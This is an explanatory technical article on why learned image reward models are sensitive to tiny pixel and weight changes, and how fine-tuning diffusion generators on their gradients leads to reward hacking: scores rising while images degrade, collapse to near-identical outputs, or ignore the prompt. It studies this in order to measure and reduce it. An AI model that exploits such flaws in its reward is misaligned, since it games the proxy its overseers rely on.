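# Sharp and flat reward landscapes: why differentiable image rewards are sensitive to small changes in images and network weights

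## Learned image rewards and fine-tuning by their gradients

A learned image reward is a neural network that takes a picture and its text prompt and returns a score, which is higher for pictures that people like better. Because the network is differentiable, it also has a gradient, which describes how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. Since 2023, researchers have used this gradient to improve text-to-image generators by passing it back through the image to the generator's weights and adjusting them to raise the score. The method is fast, but the score often keeps rising after the pictures have stopped getting better, and sometimes while they get visibly worse. One proposed explanation is that the score may rise so steeply under tiny changes to the image that its gradient mostly reflects quirks of the reward network.

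Most of these generators are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to real images and train a network to estimate that noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise z. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture given the prompt c, and the sampler removes part of it. After typically 20 to 50 steps, a clean image x remains. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the early experiments, does this in a compressed representation that a decoder then turns into pixels. If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the weights θ, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image.

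### From human comparisons to a score

Three reward models recur in this literature: ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. All of them learn from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two images and a person's choice. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that the chance of preferring image x₁ to image x₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | c) = exp r(x₁, c) / [exp r(x₁, c) + exp r(x₂, c)] = σ(r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)),

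where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights φ to make people's actual choices probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)) over pairs of a winner x_w and a loser x_l. Only score differences within a prompt enter this Bradley–Terry loss. It contains no term for how the score behaves right next to either image, and that omission matters for everything that follows.

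Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank 4 to 9 images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Their network builds on BLIP, an existing model of images and text, and merges the features of the image and prompt to output one number. It overfitted quickly, so they froze some of its layers. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, logged the choices of people who were generating images for themselves in a web app, and trained PickScore on 583,747 examples. PickScore uses the two encoders of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to encode the prompt and the image as one vector each, then multiplies their inner product by a learned constant. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built HPSv2, which has much the same design, from 798,090 choices by hired annotators.

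These models predict human choices about as well as a person does. HPSv2 matches human choices on 83.3% of the comparisons in its own test set, where two individual annotators agree with each other 78.1% of the time. On ImageReward's test set the figure is only 65.7%, but single annotators agree just 65.3% of the time there, so much of the error is disagreement among people. PickScore reached 70.5% on new prompts, against 68.0% for human judges who had not written the prompts and did not know what the user wanted. All these tests use pairs of separately generated images, so a reward model could pass them and still give quite different scores to two versions of one picture that nobody could tell apart.

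The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a neural reward model is differentiable, unlike the human judgment it replaces. The model computes a score r from the pixels x through a chain of matrix multiplications and simple functions. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for differentiating neural networks, uses this chain to compute the gradient g = ∂r/∂x. For a 512 by 512 colour image, g has 786,432 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel.

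### Carrying the gradient back to the weights

Hold the prompt and the starting noise fixed. The image is then a function of the generator's weights, and the Jacobian J = ∂x/∂θ describes how every pixel value changes with every weight. The chain rule gives

∂r/∂θ = Jᵀg.

A plain training step of size η moves the weights by ηJᵀg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image and J is the Jacobian of the image with respect to the weights. To first order, the image then moves by ηJJᵀg and the score rises by η‖Jᵀg‖². The image therefore moves only in directions the generator can produce by small changes to its weights, and any pattern in g that no such change can reproduce drops out. How much this limits the patterns training can add to the image depends on the generator, and a large one can produce a great many.

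Backpropagation computes the product Jᵀg without writing out J, but it needs the intermediate results of every denoising step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that this takes about a terabyte of GPU memory for Stable Diffusion. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters, or LoRA) instead of the full weights and recomputing intermediate results when needed.

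Memory is not the only obstacle. Every denoising step uses the same weights, so J is a sum with one term per step, and

∂r/∂θ = J₁ᵀg + J₂ᵀg + … + J_Tᵀg,

where J₁ belongs to the last step before the finished image and J_T to the first step out of pure noise. The terms for early steps pass through all the later ones, and the repeated multiplication can make them enormous. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, saw the gradient explode as they included more steps. The four methods that later work builds on differ mainly in which terms they keep.

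DRaFT-K, from Clark and colleagues, backpropagates the reward gradient through only the last K sampling steps. The sampler still runs all its steps (50 in their experiments), but a stop-gradient operation K steps before the end passes values forward and blocks derivatives. When they trained for a higher aesthetic score, results got worse beyond K = 10, and K = 1 gave the best reward for the computation used.

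For each update, AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, randomly chooses how many denoising steps to backpropagate through, from 0 to 50, so early steps sometimes receive gradient. When they first tried full backpropagation, the generator was producing the same image for every prompt within two training epochs.

ReFL, the earliest of the four, comes from Xu and colleagues' ImageReward paper. It runs the sampler without gradients to a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, keeps the gradient for that step only, and predicts the clean image directly from there. The reward model then scores this prediction. Xu and colleagues chose this range because ImageReward's scores separated good generations from bad ones only after about 30 steps. They also found that training on the final step alone was very unstable, although Clark and colleagues got good results that way.

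*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents DRTune, which spreads K steps evenly over the whole denoising process. It keeps the gradient from exploding by blocking it at the denoising network's input, so the gradient changes only by a known scalar factor from one step to the next. This discards part of the true Jacobian, but the gradient still reaches the early steps, which set an image's layout. With a reward for mirror symmetry and two hours of training on four GPUs, DRTune reduced the asymmetry measure to 0.055, while every version of the other three methods stayed above 0.72.

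These choices all concern J. Each method uses the gradient g in the same way, and if g points in a useless direction, choosing different denoising steps will not correct it.

Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO never compute the reward gradient g. They generate images, score them, and make those that score above a baseline b more probable. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the identity they use as ∂E[r(x)]/∂θ = E[(r(x) − b) · ∂log p(x)/∂θ], where p(x) is the generator's probability of producing x. These methods therefore work with any score, differentiable or not, but they learn more slowly. Clark and colleagues used reward gradients to raise an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did.

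### When the score rises and the pictures do not improve

The learned reward r only approximates the true preference r*, which is how people would judge the output. Reward hacking is a rise in r without a matching rise in r*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better output. Stronger optimisation then pushes the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that correlate with quality.

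The symptoms are easy to recognise in images. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures, over-amplified local patterns and mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing nearly the same picture. Clark and colleagues found that their models improved at first and then settled on very similar high-scoring images. The problem persists with newer scorers. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a generator trained on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, earning a high score with attractive images that violate the prompt. Mode collapse fits the definition less neatly than the other symptoms, because a score for single images does not measure variety, and people might well like each of the near-identical pictures if they saw it alone.

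Nobody can measure r* for every image during training, so researchers usually train on one reward model and check the result with others and a small panel of people. If a model is trained on HPSv2 and its HPSv2 score rises while its PickScore falls, that suggests reward hacking. If both scores rise, that is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because both reward models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP and may share its errors.

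Reward hacking can occur without gradients through the image, so a steep reward cannot be its only cause. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), CLIP and HPSv2.1 give nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt. Some policy-gradient methods divide by the spread of those scores, which amplifies tiny differences until training mostly optimizes for them.

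### Slope, curvature and three things to perturb

Suppose an image is altered by adding a faint texture of strength s, and its score is plotted against s. The slope is how fast the score changes with s at the current image, and the curvature is how fast the slope itself changes. If the plot is a straight line, the slope can be very steep while the curvature is zero, and the gradient remains a correct guide however much s changes. At the tip of a narrow peak, the slope is zero but the curvature is large, so gradients taken slightly to either side point in opposite directions.

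Adding a ripple of 0.01 · sin(1000s) to a broad hill of slope 1 never changes the score by more than 0.01, which would hardly affect a comparison between two images. Yet the ripple's slope swings between −10 and +10, and its curvature reaches 10,000. The ripple would therefore barely affect a method that uses only scores, but it would dominate the gradient that a gradient-based method follows.

When all pixels can vary, the slope is the length of the gradient g, and the curvature is described by the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness, the largest drop in reward within a small radius, depends on both. Slope also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying a reward by ten makes it ten times as steep but leaves its ranking of images unchanged. Clark and colleagues encountered this problem when they combined three rewards. The gradients differed so much in size that they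 settled on weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score.

Papers also use "sharpness" for the response to three different changes:

- **The image.** Add a small δ to x and score x + δ. The change can be any pattern of pixels, including patterns the generator would never draw.
- **The generator's weights.** Add a small ε to θ, generate again from the same noise, and score the new image. To first order the image moves by Jε, so this probes only changes the generator can make.
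- **The reward model's own weights.** Leave the image alone and alter φ. This tests whether a slightly different scorer would have given the same verdict.

A reward can be flat in one of these senses and steep in another. For example, if g consists mostly of pixel noise that the generator cannot produce, the score is steep in the image, but its slope in the generator's weights, Jᵀg, is close to zero. This distinction matters for RSA-FT, the method in Kim and Sim's *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), which perturbs the image and the generator's weights but leaves the reward model fixed.

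Kim and Sim hypothesize that a reward model r matches true preference r* best where its landscape is locally flat, and that the two diverge in sharp regions. The analogy is with adversarial examples, images with changes too small to see that make a classifier give a wrong answer. If the hypothesis holds, we can use steepness to detect where the reward may be wrong, without collecting human judgments. But human preference can also change steeply. Altering a few pixels can misspell a word on a shop sign, and a good reward model should respond to that. Whether a steep or strongly curved reward has an untrustworthy gradient therefore depends on how often r is steep where r* is not.

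## How the sharpness of a reward is measured

To find out whether steep rewards are untrustworthy, researchers first need a number for steepness. Kim and Sim use an indicator called S1, which averages the sharpness over a set of images:

S1 = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ], where the minimum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Here δ is a change to the image, ‖δ‖ is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and ρ is the perturbation radius. S1 cannot be negative, because δ = 0 is allowed. Kim and Sim track S1 while they fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward. The reward model stays fixed during fine-tuning, so S1 changes only because the generator's images change.

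An exact minimum over 786,432 pixel values is out of reach, so they take a single step of length ρ straight down the gradient:

S1 ≈ E[ r(x) − r(x − ρĝ) ].

This estimate requires computing one gradient and two scores per image. The shifted image x − ρĝ is one of the candidates in the exact definition, so the estimate can be smaller than the true drop but never larger.

### Slope and curvature inside S1

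A second-order Taylor expansion separates the two ingredients of the one-step estimate. For a small step,

r(x − ρĝ) ≈ r(x) − ρ gᵀĝ + ½ρ² ĝᵀHĝ.

Since ĝ is g scaled to length one, gᵀĝ is just the length of g, and for a single image

S1 ≈ ρ‖g‖ − ½ρ² ĝᵀHĝ.

The first term is the slope times the radius. The second term contains ĝᵀHĝ, the curvature along the gradient. When this curvature is negative, the surface levels off uphill and gets steeper downhill, so the drop is larger.

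For an image with slope 3 and ĝᵀHĝ = −40, the slope shrinks by 40 per unit of distance uphill and reaches zero after 0.075. A training step that moves the image further than that along its gradient overshoots the top. With ρ = 0.1, the slope contributes about 0.30 to S1 and the curvature about 0.20, or two fifths of the total. With ρ = 0.01, the contributions are about 0.030 and 0.002, and the curvature's share falls to a sixteenth. The slope term shrinks in proportion to ρ and the curvature term in proportion to ρ², so at a small radius S1 mostly measures the slope.

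The one-step estimate also depends on the sign of the curvature. If ĝᵀHĝ were +40, the gradient would change just as fast, but at ρ = 0.1 the estimate would be 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, a fifth of the value for −40. The step of 0.1 would go past the lowest point, which would be 0.075 away with a drop of 0.1125. With stronger upward curvature, the estimate can turn negative. One extra score, r(x + ρĝ), separates the gradient term from the curvature term. The difference r(x + ρĝ) − r(x − ρĝ) is roughly 2ρ‖g‖, and r(x + ρĝ) + r(x − ρĝ) − 2r(x) is roughly ρ² ĝᵀHĝ.

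*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves the matching result for a network's loss as a function of its weights. At a small radius, the worst-case change depends mainly on the slope, except where the slope is zero, such as at a minimum. There it depends mainly on the largest curvature. Most research on sharpness concerns trained networks close to a minimum, so it is mainly about curvature. Reward fine-tuning scores images whose reward is still rising, so S1 at a small radius mainly measures slope, and findings about flat minima do not automatically apply.

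The expansion is also inaccurate if the surface changes direction within the radius. Adding a ripple to the hill of slope 1 gives, for example, r = s + 0.01 · sin(1000s). The slope at s = 0 is now 11, so for ρ = 0.01 the first term predicts a drop of 0.11. But a step of that length crosses more than one full ripple, and the score drops by only 0.005. Even the lowest point within the radius is only 0.018 down. The ripple's steep sides determine S1 when the radius is far below the ripple's width, but at a larger radius the ripple adds only its small height. S1 is therefore hard to interpret without its ρ. Kim and Sim compared 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for their training method and chose 0.01. Plotting S1 against ρ would show which case applies to a given reward model, since a straight line through the origin indicates that slope accounts for nearly all of S1.

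### Other measures and what they miss

The alternatives differ in cost and in which of the two ingredients they contain.

| Measure | Cost per image | Responds to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step S1 | 1 gradient, 2 scores | Slope, and curvature along ĝ if ρ is large enough | Lower scores in other directions |
| Gradient length | 1 gradient | Slope | Narrow peaks, where the slope is zero |
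| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | About 2 gradients per round, often 20 rounds or more | Strongest curvature in any direction | Slope |
| Many-step search | 1 gradient per step, about 20 steps | Largest drop it can find | Lower points that the search does not reach |
| Average drop under noise | 1 score per noise sample | Average curvature | Slope, and rare bad directions |

The gradient length needs no choice of radius and is provably linked to the drop. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the score drops by at most S anywhere within radius ρ, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then the slope at the centre is at most S/ρ + βρ/2. In the example with curvature +40, this bound is 0.1125/0.1 + 40 · 0.1/2 = 3.125, just above the actual slope of 3. A flat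 neighbourhood therefore guarantees a gentle slope only if the surface is smooth and S bounds the drop in every direction.

The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes it as a common working measure of flatness for trained networks. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, H has 618 billion entries and would fill about 2.5 terabytes, so the eigenvalue is computed by power iteration, which doesn't require writing H out. Power iteration starts from a random pattern v the size of the image, computes Hv, scales the result to length one and repeats. Backpropagation can compute Hv without H because Hv is the gradient of gᵀv with respect to x. Each round amplifies the part of v that lies along the most strongly curved direction. If the two largest eigenvalues are 40 and 36, the part along the second direction shrinks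 by a tenth per round relative to the part along the first, and reducing it to a tenth of its initial relative size takes 22 rounds. The method finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, and vᵀHv then gives its sign. The eigenvalue is zero on a perfectly straight ramp, however steep. Its direction may also be unrelated to g, in which case training might never move the image that way. Measuring how quickly the gradient changes along its own direction takes less computation, because it needs only a single product, Hĝ.

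A many-step search comes closest to the definition of S1. It recomputes the gradient at the perturbed image, steps downhill again, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. Andriushchenko and colleagues run such a search over network weights with Auto-PGD, an algorithm that sets its own step sizes, and find that 20 steps are usually enough. Kim and Sim nevertheless prefer a single step, because it correlated best with preference scores in their experiments. More steps estimate the exact drop better, so this result is odd if the exact drop is what matters. One possible explanation is that the slope predicts preference scores better than the exact drop does, and a single step measures little besides the slope. Another is that a strong search finds a large drop near almost every image, so its results no longer distinguish between images.

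If every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the expected drop in the score is −½σ² tr H, where tr H is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The slope cancels because each noise pattern is as likely as its negative. Noise therefore measures curvature separately from slope, even for scores that have no gradient, but it averages over every direction. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of −40 and all the others are zero. Noise with a typical total length of 0.1 then lowers the score by about 0.00000025 on average, while a step of the same length along the curved direction lowers it by 0.20 from curvature alone.

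### How the choice of norm changes the answer

*Flatness After All?* (2025) notes that curvature has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure distances and angles, and that much of the literature adopts the ordinary Euclidean rule without discussion. For images, the choice of rule affects the slope term as well as the curvature.

To first order, a change δ alters the score by gᵀδ, and the worst δ depends on which changes the limit allows:

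- **Euclidean length at most ρ.** The worst change is −ρĝ, and the drop is ρ‖g‖.
- **No pixel value may change by more than ρ.** The worst change moves every value by the full ρ against the sign of its gradient entry. The drop is ρ times the sum of the absolute entries of g.
- **The absolute changes may add up to at most ρ.** The worst change spends everything on the single most sensitive value, and the drop is ρ times the largest absolute entry of g.

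Two images with the same Euclidean slope can therefore rank very differently under another norm. Suppose both have slope 3. If the first image's gradient is all on one colour value of one pixel, its absolute entries also sum to 3. If the second image's gradient is spread evenly over all 786,432 values, its absolute entries sum to 3 · √786,432, or about 2,660. Under a limit on the largest pixel change, the second image looks 887 times as sharp as the first, while under the Euclidean limit they are equally sharp.

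By the same arithmetic, a change at a Euclidean radius of 0.01, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.000011. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit file is 0.0039, about 350 times as large. Research on adversarial examples typically limits the largest change to any single value instead. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) allows every value to change by up to 8/255, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 28 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. A reward could therefore be hard to fool at the first scale and easy to fool at the second.

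None of these norms matches human vision. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel produces a large distance under all three, although hardly anyone would notice.

### Perturbing the generator's weights

For a change ε to the generator's weights, the analogous drop is

E[ r(x(θ)) − min r(x(θ + ε)) ], where the minimum runs over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ_w.

To first order, a weight change ε changes the score by gᵀJε. The worst ε of length ρ_w therefore points opposite to Jᵀg and lowers the score by ρ_w times the length of Jᵀg. Multiplying the image slope g by Jᵀ removes every pattern that the generator cannot produce.

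The second derivative of the score with respect to θ is JᵀHJ plus a term that weights the second derivatives of the pixel values by the entries of g. This second term comes from the generator's nonlinearity, and it remains even when the reward is linear in the pixels, so that H = 0. High curvature in the generator's weights therefore does not prove that the reward model itself is highly curved.

The measured sharpness also depends on whether each image gets its own ε or all images share one. The first-order drop is ρ_w times the average length of Jᵀg with separate perturbations, and ρ_w times the length of the average Jᵀg with a shared one. The shared drop is smaller if Jᵀg points in different directions for different images. In work on classifiers, m is the number of examples that share a perturbation, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that earlier studies found worst-case sharpness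 more predictive when m was small.

Ackermann and colleagues use a simpler estimate for language models. At each checkpoint they draw 32 random perturbations of the weights, measure the average reward after each one, and record the largest drop. When they trained Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, this sampled sharpness and the gradient length both fell after the reward had levelled off. The estimate needs no worst-case search, but every perturbed model has to produce its own outputs before the reward model can score them.

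Random draws are poor at finding the worst direction when there are many weights. With d weights, the overlap between a random direction of length one and any fixed direction, such as that of steepest descent, averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. The largest overlap among 32 draws is about 2/√d. For a billion weights, √d is about 31,600, so the best draw produces roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the first-order drop in the steepest direction. More draws hardly help, because the best overlap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The slope can therefore be steep even when the sampled drop is small, and the bound that links the drop to the slope does not apply to a sampled drop.

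Stutz and colleagues measured the sharpness of image classifiers with random weight perturbations half as long as each layer's weights, and with deliberately harmful ones at most 0.075% as long as the weights. In their baseline network, the harmful perturbations raised the loss by 6.48 and the random ones by 1.21, although the harmful ones were hundreds of times shorter. One of their training methods gave a loss surface that looked flat along random directions and very sharp along harmful ones. Random perturbations miss the worst direction, but across the models, the sharpness measured with them had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on adversarial images, against 0.54 for the worst-case measure. The worst-case measure also depended more on the chosen radius.

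*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) averages over random perturbations instead of taking the maximum. It adds Gaussian noise, scaled to the size of the parameters, to a language model's weights and records the mean increase in training loss. The increase was 0.4434 after ordinary training and 0.0598 after sharpness-aware training. Both models were tested on the same 32 prompts with the same random seeds, so chance differences in the noise do not explain the gap. The slope cancels in the average, so at small noise the test compares average curvature. It does not show which model's loss rises faster in its worst direction.

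### Units, pixel range and resolution

Like the slope, S1 depends on the units of the score, so its raw values cannot be compared across reward models. In Kim and Sim's tests, images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 average 24.02 on HPSv2.1, 21.02 on PickScore and −0.147 on ImageReward for one set of prompts, and the three scales are unrelated. Dividing S1 by the spread of scores among different images for the same prompt would remove the unit and express the drop as a fraction of the usual difference in score between images.

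The pixel range has a similar effect. If one program stores pixel values from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 1, the gradient for the same picture is half as large in the second program, because a change of one unit there changes the brightness half as much. At a fixed radius ρ, the slope term halves and the curvature term falls to a quarter. A published radius is therefore hard to reuse without the pixel range, which Kim and Sim do not state.

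Resolution also affects the measured sharpness, because CLIP-based reward models shrink every image to a fixed size before scoring it. Suppose an image of 512 by 512 pixels is enlarged to 1024 by 1024, and the shrinking step recovers the original exactly by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels. Each gradient entry of the original becomes four entries a quarter as large in the enlarged copy, so the sum of absolute entries stays the same but the Euclidean length halves. A fixed Euclidean ρ therefore gives half the slope term for the enlarged copy, although the reward model receives the same picture. Kim and Sim use ρ = 0.01 at both resolutions. Comparisons between checkpoints of a single run avoid all these problems, as long as the reward model, the radius and the image format stay the same.

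### Changing the sharpness without changing the network

Measures that perturb weights have a further weakness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same function can have almost any sharpness. Their argument uses rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying the weights before such a unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights after it by α keeps every output of the network the same but changes the gradient and the Hessian with respect to the weights.

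A network with two weights shows this. Its output is θ₂ · max(0, θ₁z), its input z is 1, and its loss is half the squared distance of the output from 1. With θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, the loss is zero and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is θ₁² + θ₂² = 2. With θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = 0.1, the function is identical, but the eigenvalue is 100.01. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden layer of such units, a suitable rescaling factor α can push the largest eigenvalue at a minimum above any chosen value, provided the Hessian there is not zero. Measuring the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant does not solve the problem, because that volume is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. Stutz and colleagues rescaled a trained classifier by a factor of two in each direction, which changed its largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 in one case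 and 7,936 in the other, without any change in robustness.

The image-space S1 is immune to this, since neither x nor r(x) depends on how scale is divided among a network's weights, but the version that perturbs the generator is affected. Transformers have similar symmetries, for example between the two matrices whose product determines how strongly one part of the input attends to another. Low-rank adapters, which add a product BA of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix, also have one, because multiplying B by α while dividing A by α leaves the product unchanged. Kim and Sim train such adapters, with rank 4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and rank 64 on larger generators. If a perturbation of fixed length acts on A and B directly, the measured sharpness depends on how scale is divided between them.

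Several groups have responded by making the allowed perturbation grow with the weights. An early proposal, *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), multiplies a curvature-based measure by the squared length of the weights. Stutz and colleagues limit the perturbation of each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's length. *ASAM* (2021) introduces adaptive sharpness, which usually scales the limit separately for each weight, so that a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight example, this means multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of its two weights, which gives both versions of the network a largest eigenvalue of 2.

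Another approach measures the size of a perturbation by its effect on the network's output. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each weight. For an image generator, the equivalent would be to limit ‖Jε‖, the first-order change in the image, instead of ‖ε‖. The worst drop would then be the radius times the length of the part of g that the generator can reproduce. Computing it requires solving a very large system of equations involving J.

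Requiring a sharpness measure to be invariant rules out some measures but leaves more than one. *Flatness After All?* points out that every metric yields an invariant version of the Hessian, and that the choice of metric can decide whether a flat or a sharp minimum is preferable. Accounting for the scale of the weights also doesn't fix the scale of the output. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness still changes when a classifier's raw outputs grow. They also tested a version that divides those outputs by their spread, much like dividing a reward by the spread of its scores.

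They found mainly that even the invariant measures predict poorly how well modern networks generalise. They tested vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned versions of CLIP and of the language model BERT. Across 56 of the vision transformers, the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several settings, sharper models did better on data unlike the training set. Sharpness correlated mostly with training choices such as the learning rate, and those choices were associated with better generalisation in some setups and worse in others.

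Other studies are more favourable. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses an invariant measure called relative flatness, which had one of the strongest links to small generalisation gaps in the study that introduced it. These studies all test whether the sharpness of a loss with respect to a network's weights predicts that network's errors on new data. S1 measures the sharpness of a fixed reward model with respect to the image, so the negative results do not refute its use. They do suggest checking whether S1 correlates with preference scores only because both change during fine-tuning.

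## Why tiny image changes move the score, and how fine-tuning exploits them

A steep reward can do harm because its steepest directions don't always lead to better pictures. Networks trained on images usually have some steep directions that people cannot see, and researchers found these in classifiers ten years before image generators began to be trained on reward gradients. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained classifier give a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the typical change was 0.0065 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels in an 8-bit file.

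Random changes of that size do almost nothing. On handwritten digits, targeted changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 made a small network misclassify every digit. Gaussian noise sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the harmful images lie in small "pockets" that random sampling almost never finds.

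### Many small effects with the same sign

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, one that doesn't assume adversarial images lie in rare pockets. Small changes to the input can greatly change the output of even a linear function if the input has enough dimensions.

Suppose every entry of the reward's gradient g has size 0.0001, with a mixture of signs, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value by one grey level, 1/255, then moves the score by only 0.0000004. If all 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 image change by one grey level, each in the direction of its own gradient entry, the effects add up to

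786,432 × 0.0001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.31.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical total is

√786,432 × 0.0001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.00035.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score lead of 0.31 means people should prefer the higher-scoring picture 58% of the time, even though the two look the same. When n pixel values each change by a small, equal amount, the total change in score grows in proportion to n if the signs of the changes match those of the gradient, but only in proportion to √n if the signs are random.

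None of this requires curvature, since the reward in the example is linear (H = 0). Its slope is only 0.089. At the radius of 0.01 that Kim and Sim use, S1 would be about 0.0009, far below the 0.31 from a change of one grey level.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear account with logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but shifting each pixel by 0.25 against the model's weights raised the error rate to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of such altered digits wrong. Training on altered digits cut that error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on digits with a random ±0.25 added to each pixel cut it only to 86.2%.

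Deep networks are not exactly linear. Networks built from rectified linear units consist of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a way to find every piece along a line between two images. It shows that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, and that the line between them crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong to me, because the arithmetic above only requires most gradient entries to keep their sign over a distance of one grey level, and a path can cross many pieces whose slopes are nearly the same.

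### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Linearity explains how small gradient entries add up, but not why a network learns them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of these entries reflect real patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the small image change that weakens the correlation most. A faint texture can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training makes a classifier rely on any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

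They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a wrong class for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class always got the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% is more telling because the visible content of those training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so only the invisible changes could have taught the classifier the right one.

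The two-class model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse also shows why a classifier's output is steep along such features. Suppose a visible feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while an invisible feature averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the two are independent, the best linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 400. The invisible feature separates the classes better, so relying on it improves accuracy, but it also makes the output 400 times as steep along the invisible feature as along the visible one.

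A reward model could learn such features in the same way. If a generator that people tend to like leaves a faint texture in its images, the texture helps predict which image wins, and responding steeply to it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. Adding the texture to a worse picture would then raise r but not r*. Researchers could easily adapt the CIFAR-10 experiment to test this. They would alter the losing image in each pair until the reward model ranks it first, swap the labels, and train a new reward model on the result. If the new model predicted ordinary human choices more than half the time, the invisible changes must contain real information about preferences.

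*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are, arguing that truly useful patterns should also be enough for learning good general representations of images. This dispute matters less for fine-tuning, because a pattern can mislead training even if it raises the score of only one reward model.

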